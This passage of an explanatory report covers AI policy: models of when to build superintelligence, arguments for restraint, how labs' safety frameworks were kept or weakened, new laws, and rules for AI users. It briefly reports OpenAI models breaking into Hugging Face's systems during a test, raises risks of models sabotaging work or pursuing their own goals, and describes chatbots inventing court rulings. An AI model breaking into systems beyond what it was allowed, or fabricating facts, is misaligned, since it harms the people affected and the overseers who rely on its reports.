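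These sums are enormous, and they depend on guesses about how well the spending would work. In a third of Jones's simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. But the calculation shows that people can favor far more safety work out of self-interest alone. Shulman and Thornley also find in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending against catastrophes, without relying on the interests of distant generations.

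### How long should people wait?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026), a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), considers whether to delay building it. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough, and about 170,000 people die every day. He counts only the interests of people who already exist.

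People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would then raise average life expectancy even if the chance of killing everyone were as high as 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, launching it immediately would raise average life expectancy only if that chance were below about 33%.

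Those limits apply when the alternative is never to build it. If people can wait while safety improves, Bostrom's assumptions imply that they should launch once the risk has fallen to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*k* + *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the rate after it, and *k* measures how fast the risk falls. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5% (1/40) and *m*₁ at about 0.07% (1/1,400). If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *k* is 0.105 and *p*\* is 18.6%. If the risk starts at 20%, people should wait only eight months.

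Bostrom's death rate has a large effect on this result. Carlsmith uses 0.75%, the share of the world's population that actually dies each year, and suspects that Bostrom's figure is too high. Carlsmith also considers humanity as a whole, which survives the deaths of individuals and loses everything only in a catastrophe. He assumes a 0.1% chance each year of one from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Putting each figure into the same formula gives very different waits:

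| What people lose by waiting | Yearly loss | Risk at which to launch | Wait, starting from a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people's lives, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 18.6% | 8 months |
| Living people's lives, at the current death rate | 0.75% | 6.0% | 11 years |
| Humanity's chance of surviving other dangers | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |

(The last row assumes that superintelligence would remove the other dangers completely.)

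The current death rate is the better guide to a short delay because it reflects how many people would die during it. That rate is low because much of the world's population is young. Over a long wait, today's population would age and its death rate would rise, so eleven years is too long, but the best wait would probably still be several years. Bostrom's figure of eight months therefore depends heavily on a simplification.

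The last row shows why future generations matter so much. For people who count only the living, every death during the delay is a loss. People who care most about humanity's long future lose much less by waiting, so they can hold out until the risk is very low. Even so, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), which also weighs AI against other dangers to humanity, found that a risk of a few percent could easily be rational to take. Carlsmith thinks several years of delay would probably be worthwhile in an ideal world, but doubts that safety would keep improving fast enough to justify decades.

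The speed of safety research matters as much as the death rate. With Bostrom's figures, if safety work removed only 1% of the remaining risk each year, people should launch immediately at any risk below about 69%. If it removed half each year and the risk started at 20%, they should wait 2.6 years. Other assumptions also change the result. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, valuing each future year 3% less than the one before lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it is best to launch immediately.

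Bostrom thinks safety research would advance fastest just after developers had built a system capable enough to be dangerous, because they could then test that system and use it to help with the research. He therefore recommends moving quickly toward that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". By this reasoning, the 2023 letter called for a pause too early.

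But waiting to slow down until a company has a dangerous system may not be safe. In Bostrom's model the danger comes only at launch, but the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so during a test. The company would also have to recognize when its system had become dangerous, and resist pressure from competitors when that would be hardest.

Bostrom and Jones both average over possible outcomes, so they consider a 10% chance that everyone dies as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones points out that many people think extinction is worse, which would justify more caution.

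In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A critic on LessWrong expected people to quote the paper as support for speed in general, despite its careful qualifications. Bostrom replied that he did not endorse counting only existing people as the whole of ethics, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view.

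### When restraint helps

Carlsmith's case for restraint begins with the possibility that developers will need more time to make the next generation of AI safe than competition allows them. If they do, somebody has to slow down or humanity takes the risk. He thinks even a few extra years could make a significant difference.

Rivals may also find it easier to agree than people assume. In his example, two countries could each build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if both go slowly. You do better to rush if the other country is rushing, but if it is going slowly, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, which few advantages would justify. As in the stag hunt between companies, a government that assumes its rival will never cooperate can bring about the race it fears. The reasoning fails if one side doesn't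 believe in the danger, because that side will rush whatever the other does.

A developer with a lead can use some of that time for safety work without falling behind. This needs no treaty, but the delay can't be longer than the lead, which Bostrom estimates is only a few months for the current leader. A developer with no lead can leave the race and publish safety research, but the others will keep building AI.

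Carlsmith is more hopeful about national law. A government could require a company to submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before taking a dangerous step. A neutral body could then judge the case, much as aviation authorities already certify aircraft they don't build. Companies could keep competing and keep their methods secret from one another.

That is much harder between hostile countries. If American developers had to show an international body how their model worked, Chinese inspectors might pass on what they learned, and American inspectors might do the same with Chinese models. The inspections that let safe development continue could therefore help secret projects catch up. Countries could avoid this by banning all further development, but then they would have no way to decide when it was safe to resume.

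Enforcement would depend largely on controlling chips, because a few companies make the most advanced ones and big data centers are hard to hide, but better methods are much easier to conceal. If the computing needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Research might slow during a pause, since experiments need chips too, but AI systems that do research might speed it up. Carlsmith guesses that a large group of countries could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

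Past experience gives a little encouragement. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* describes a surprisingly varied record of countries delaying or giving up technologies, including some that had seemed inevitable. This record doesn't establish that restraint would be easy or wise for AI.

The time gained by a delay also has to be used well. Carlsmith's priority is research on making AI safe, much of it done by AI systems, so he would let developers keep using some capable models during a slowdown. He prefers checks at each new level of ability to a single pause, after which the same race might resume. The checks would also have to account for the harm of waiting, since demanding near-certain proof of safety could leave humanity exposed to other dangers for too long.

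### How restraint can backfire

Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power. A strict international limit might lead governments to merge AI development into one project, or to rely on one country with overwhelming military strength to enforce the limit. Whoever controlled that project could abuse it. Restricting research methods as well as chips might require surveillance that he finds frightening in itself. Governments could reduce these dangers by dividing oversight among several bodies and setting expiry dates, but these safeguards can be hard to maintain once an institution is powerful.

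Democracies could also lose their lead in AI by holding back. If they alone slow down, or if an agreement requires them to share their methods, authoritarian governments might catch up and use AI to entrench themselves. Carlsmith thinks that people worried about AI safety have often been too reluctant to admit this trade-off.

Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early and nothing bad happened, people might refuse to pause later, when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, where the public would see less of it. A temporary ban could also become permanent, and nobody would receive the benefits the delay was meant to make safe.

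These dangers are much greater for a global ban than for the six-month pause the signatories asked for in 2023, or for one company slowing down and giving up part of its lead. Carlsmith also points out that a race can itself concentrate power in the company or government that wins it. A slower pace might give legislatures and courts time to prepare limits on that power.

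## Companies' safety promises since 2023: what was kept, changed or dropped

No major lab paused when the signatories of the 2023 open letter asked it to. Over the following months, companies instead made voluntary commitments to test their models, publish the results and, in some cases, stop if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards. They have mostly kept the commitments that required little sacrifice, and have weakened or withdrawn several that could have lost them business or a lead over competitors.

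### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find flaws, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased models from theft and to reward people who report faults. They also promised to label AI-made sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

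The July version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company slightly behind the leaders could launch its best model without any of the commitments applying to it. For companies that joined in September, the White House changed the scope to cover any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to state in it what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Z.ai, a Chinese company that signed in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, still had no published framework two years later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral, a French signatory,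 had not published a full one.

### How an if-then promise works

Anthropic (2023) published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic that had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026.

Under most of these frameworks, if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further. People who disagree about how soon AI could help someone make a biological weapon can still agree on what to do if it can. An if-then promise also requires very little of a company until a model has the ability, which makes it easy to sign.

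Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In the 2023 policy, a model needed level 3 if it could complete half of a list of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help, or if access to it would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse. Anthropic then had to secure the model well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal it. The security had to be ready before training continued, because a stolen model is dangerous even if it is never released. Anthropic could release the model only after experts had tried hard to misuse it and found no risk of catastrophe.

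Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since acted on their rules. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards, including classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It did so as a precaution, without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's strictest rule took effect in 2026. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of any model with a "Critical" level of dangerous ability until it had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced in September that Astra was the first of its models to reach that level in hacking. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its protections, which it then judged sufficient for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework by then, because its models were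 reaching the thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. The rule slowed some work, but OpenAI itself decided whether Astra had crossed the threshold and when the safeguards were good enough.

### Grading the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company protects children or has a program to detect insider threats. It answered each question for 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

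The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, and each scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company with good security has reasons not to publish details that could help thieves, and some signatories hardly train models of their own. The companies had not promised to publish what they did, except in their commitment on public reporting.

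Yes-or-no questions also can't measure quality. OpenAI gets the same score for internal testing whether the tests take nine days or six months. Staff complaints about GPT-4o couldn't lower its score either, because Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports. They thought this was fairer because companies could then control their scores through what they disclosed, but it means the scores reflect openness as much as conduct. The scores also don't show what the commitments changed, because most companies would have tested their models anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making such promises, companies report what they have done about each one.

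The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter, grades companies on a wider range of practices. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey. Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for "existential safety", which includes plans for keeping control of far more capable systems, was a D+, and six companies received an F.

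These grades depend heavily on who gives them. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and several, including Stuart Russell, have long warned of catastrophe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, so their low grades may partly reflect missing answers. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers choose their own safeguards. The complaint may be fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the full framework it promised in Seoul.

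Neither study measures how much harm the promises prevented. A company can have an excellent framework and still have a serious accident, or have no framework but sell models too weak to do much damage. The index does track changes over time, and its experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. The experts called this moving the goalposts. Comparing the old promises with the new ones gives a better idea of how much the companies gave up.

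### OpenAI's 20% for safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had in 2023, spread over four years. This was less than it sounded, because the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI's supply grew. If OpenAI had 100 units in 2023, the team would receive 20 units over four years, or five a year. If the supply grew to 400 units a year, the team's share would be just over 1%.

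The team apparently did not receive even that. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. When Leike resigned that month, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it and said it would integrate the work into the rest of its research. It did not replace the pledge at the time.

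An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have checked this promise easily, since it specified an amount and a time period. Nobody outside the company had that access, so the public heard about the shortfall only after the team's leaders had left.

### OpenAI's rule about rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels and added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. It reasoned that such a release could greatly increase the danger to the world, and that its own safeguards would then do less to reduce that danger.

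Fortune (2025) contrasted OpenAI's old limit of medium risk with its new willingness to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The contrast is partly due to a change in definition, because the 2023 levels for release measured risk after safeguards, while the 2025 levels measure a model's abilities before safeguards. A model with high ability but very good safeguards might have passed under either version.

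The clause about rivals does loosen OpenAI's commitments, however. It makes the company's caution depend partly on its most careless competitor, although OpenAI must stay more protective than that competitor. Experts were divided over the revision as a whole. Fortune reported that some praised OpenAI for voluntarily publishing an updated framework and saw improvements in it.

OpenAI also removed persuasion, which it may have underrated in GPT-4o, from the framework. In 2023 it had assigned the highest level of danger to a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. It now argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its other policies still prohibit using its products to manipulate political views. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework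 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed that society also has to deal with persuasive AI, but thought that this did not excuse the company. His objection seems right, because a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything could surely cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it.

### Google's pledge not to build weapons

Google published its AI principles in 2018, after staff protests over its Pentagon contract. The principles listed applications the company would not pursue, such as weapons and other technologies designed mainly to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms.

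In February 2025 Google removed the list. It now promises human oversight, careful checks and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it does not rule out any type of product. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI, and said that democracies should lead and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Human Rights Watch responded that the decision showed why voluntary principles could not replace binding law.

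Google's pledge was one of the most specific by any AI company, which is probably why the company had to remove it. With a vague promise of responsibility, Google could have worked on weapons and still claimed to comply. The specific wording made the change obvious but did not prevent it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also gradually dropped their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026.

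### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the 2023 version of its scaling policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models or delay their release whenever it could not meet the required safety standards. It added that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

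As Williams and Freund explain, the 2023 version of Anthropic's safety policy already allowed the company to loosen its restrictions, but only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, also allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

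The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists changes to smaller promises too. In March 2025, two months before it first activated level 3 safeguards, Anthropic dropped a 2023 promise to define its tests for level 4 before training a level 3 model. In May 2025, it also excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that level 3 security had to withstand, arguing that the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not affect the risk much. Earlier, in the policy's first year, Anthropic had completed one set of tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It reported the lapse itself, then extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush them.

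The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It wrote that it could not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It kept its existing level 3 protections, but it had also planned to require itself to have security strong enough to stop most governments from stealing a model, and it turned that into a recommendation for the whole industry.

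Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. In any other situation, it would only "strongly consider" a pause.

The promise to match careful competitors would suit a stag hunt, a situation in which each company does best by being careful if the others are too. But Anthropic needs strong evidence that each of these competitors is being careful, so a single careless or secretive company can cancel the promise. The promise to use a lead is also narrow, because the leading companies are usually only months apart.

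Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the revision. It argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped. Finally, it said that no single company could achieve the strongest security it had considered, which the research organization RAND had judged "currently not possible".

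The thresholds had also turned out to be hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since this could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates the difficulty. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that this model had not reached the threshold at which a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk that the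 model would pursue goals of its own. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. But two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one, at which a model could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In an example from a later version of the policy, if more computing and better methods together made models 9 times larger in effect each year, doubling that rate would make them 81 times larger in a year.

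Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

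Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favorably. They think being honest is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not follow. They also value Anthropic's new Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months and which also cover some models that only its staff use. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because its rivals' models are also dangerous, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. But Anthropic mostly assesses itself, and Williams and Freund doubt that admitting unacceptable risk in a report would alarm governments as much as a pause would.

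Nobody has shown that Anthropic trained or released a model that its old pause commitment prohibited. The company wrote that it had not yet faced a choice between pausing alone and continuing alongside less careful rivals, but that it expected to. So it withdrew the promise before it had to pause alone to keep it, which is different from breaking it, though the difference is small for anyone who had counted on Anthropic to stop.

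Russell goes further, saying that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is "demonstrably unsafe". The new policies are not that permissive. OpenAI can relax its safeguards only if the overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and Anthropic must publish its reasons for accepting a risk. But both companies can now release models that their first policies would have ruled out.

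### Does good practice spread?

Anthropic's founders expected the company to reduce the risk from AI partly through a race to the top. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how this works in hiring. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice. When they accept, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. A company could therefore adopt a safety practice to attract engineers, even if its leaders didn't care about safety. Amodei thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

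Amodei gives no figures, but companies have borrowed from each other. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic published its own. In the 2025 version, OpenAI notes that its separate reports on abilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped it decide which risks to track. Anthropic writes that some other companies have adopted classifiers like its own to guard against biological weapons.

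It's less clear that competition caused this. Anthropic based its 2023 policy on an idea that ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR, was developing, and in Seoul, governments asked companies to write such frameworks. The practices that spread also required fairly little of companies. A framework takes some staff time, and Anthropic's later classifiers added only about 1% to the computing needed to run a model. Four of the leading companies have weakened their unilateral promises to pause, which could require far more of them.

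Bad practices can spread the same way. Anthropic added the exception for careless rivals to its policy in October 2024, and OpenAI added one six months later, though it may not have copied Anthropic's. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a more basic objection. Anthropic tries to stay at the front because rivals pay more attention to a leader, but its progress also pushes them to build more powerful AI. He thinks the added influence isn't worth this, because even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. He also writes that a company can still influence others from behind, though less strongly, which Mowshowitz takes as a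 reason not to race for the lead. Mowshowitz's smaller doubt is that job candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever they think it values, and so mislead other companies about what attracts engineers.

Nobody has measured how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals or how much harm the copied practices have prevented. The argument for a race to the top is most convincing for safeguards that are cheap or popular with customers. Such a race offers much less protection against dangers that a company could avoid only by slowing down, because a rival that also slowed down might gain a few recruits but fall behind.

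### Where promises became law

Lawmakers have turned part of the frameworks into legal duties. Anthropic had hoped its policy would influence legislation and counts this as a success. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply mainly to large companies that train the most powerful models. The European Union's AI Act also covers somewhat smaller models, and its code of practice sets out one way to comply.

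| Law | Main duties | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
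| AI Act (European Union) | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most powerful models; report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $300 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

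SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, but the company decides how demanding the framework is. It can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If SB 53 had applied in 2024, OpenAI would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessments for GPT-4o. But it could still have finished the tests in nine days, unless it had promised in its framework to take longer. The law is more useful against deception, because it prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

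Companies have also separated their legal duties from their broader promises. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for California's law and the European code, and said its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. A regulator would therefore probably struggle to enforce the most ambitious promises, such as halting development of a model with critical abilities, unless the company repeated them in its compliance document.

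The European rules are stricter in that the Commission can judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, as well as whether the company followed its own plan. The code of practice is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it does.

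Congress might still bar states from making their own rules for frontier AI, a question that Amodei described in November 2026 as hotly debated. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz agrees. If Congress overrode the state laws without imposing similar duties, American companies would have to keep a safety framework only where European law required one.

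## Rules for people who use AI since 2023, and how far they are followed

The new safety laws apply to companies that train AI, not to the people who use it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, journals, courts, employers and AI companies have written separate rules for users. These rules should be easier to keep than a promise to pause, because a scientist or lawyer rarely loses much by following them. But they have to pass the same four tests as companies' promises: clarity, adoption, compliance and prevention.

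### Disclosure in scientific papers

Most leading journals let authors write with AI as long as they disclose it. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals ranked in the top quarter of their fields. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required disclosure, 27 banned authors from using AI, two allowed it without disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

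He and Bu also used patterns in wording to estimate how much AI-generated text appeared in 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. The amount rose sharply from 2023, about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. This similarity is weaker evidence that the policies failed than the paper's title suggests, because nearly all of them allow authors to use AI for writing and editing. An author who does so and discloses it has followed the rule.

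Disclosure is therefore the better test, and very few authors disclosed their use of AI. In a full-text search of 75,172 papers published since 2023, He and Bu found only 76, about one in a thousand, whose authors reported using AI to help with the writing. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, when the estimated share of AI content was about 40 times as high. Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy, but about 70% of all the journals had one, so there is no obvious sign that the policies increased disclosure.

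The true disclosure rate is probably a little higher. He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments, but a few journals collect them in a cover letter or submission form. They also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some policies may have been too new to have an effect. Their method can also mistake formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, for AI writing. These problems are unlikely to explain a gap of 40 to one.

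Few authors follow the rule, though it takes only one sentence to do so. He and Bu suggest that many don't know about it or aren't sure how much use they have to report. Others may fear that reviewers will doubt the originality of their work. Authors who don't disclose their use run little risk, because the statistical method works only on large groups of papers and can't prove that a particular author used AI. Evidently, even a rule that is easy to follow can fail if people are slightly worse off for being honest.

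Better compliance might not prevent much harm either. Disclosing the use of AI is separate from checking its output, so an author can follow the disclosure rule and still publish a reference that doesn't exist. Reviewers may not catch the mistake, and Fortune (2026) cites a study that found more than half of researchers probably use AI when they review papers.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have the legal and professional accountability that Mittelstadt found missing among AI developers. Courts already required accurate filings, and could punish lawyers who submitted false ones, before chatbots were available for legal research, so accuracy is a binding duty for lawyers and not just a responsibility norm.

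The best-known breach is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York. Lawyers for a man suing an airline cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a false opinion.

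That account comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. He mainly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. He had found 206 by July 2025 (NPR, 2025) and 2,334 by November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Part of the increase reflects his own searching, which began only in April 2025, and the count leaves out filings that nobody caught.

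The number of cases has recently started to fall. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a drop of nearly a fifth. By late November he had found 117 for the fourth quarter, but the quarter was not over, and he will probably add more cases as people report them. Charlotin credits the fall largely to better AI models and tools. He has an interest in that explanation, since he has developed a citation checker, but it is plausible because judges had been fining lawyers since 2023 and the cases kept multiplying until this year.

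Penalties vary widely. One judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course (AFP, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). A federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). In a murder appeal in New Mexico, ChatGPT invented police testimony, and the state's highest court fined the lawyer who submitted it (The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*). In November 2026, the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer over a submission full of errors (So, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*, 2026).

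The growth of the database doesn't show that penalties don't work, because the use of AI was growing at the same time. In one survey, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). If AI-assisted filings doubled while the number with invented cases rose by half, the share with invented cases would fall by a quarter, even though the database had grown. Nobody knows the real share, because nobody has counted the AI-assisted filings. Charlotin himself thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

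Most of the cases also involve people without a lawyer, as Hicks notes. They may never have heard that chatbots invent court rulings. A court can dismiss their claims or order them to pay costs, but the legal profession can't discipline them because they have no license to lose.

The greatest advantage courts have over journals may be that an opposing lawyer gains by finding a false citation and can often check it in minutes. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes research consistent with this, in which service workers failed to check AI's output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. A fine probably does little to deter someone who doesn't expect anyone to check.

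### Anthropic's limits on military use

AI companies also write rules for their customers. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work, but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Contract terms like these are stronger than an ordinary usage policy because a court can in principle enforce them, but the customer has to agree to them first.

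The department wanted different terms, and in January 2026 its head, Pete Hegseth, told it to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes a federal appeals court's account of what followed. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept, but the company refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The restrictions also cover contractors who use Claude in their work for the department.

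According to *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), the Pentagon's central argument is that it need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. There is also a democratic case for this position, because elected governments make the laws on force and surveillance, and voters can't remove an AI company's directors.

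Anthropic wanted assurances about two uses that it considered unacceptable even if they were legal. There is a good case for this position, because laws written before this technology may not prohibit everything they should. In court, Anthropic argued that its designation as a security risk was arbitrary, exceeded the department's authority and violated the Constitution. A department that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, but declaring the supplier a security risk goes much further.

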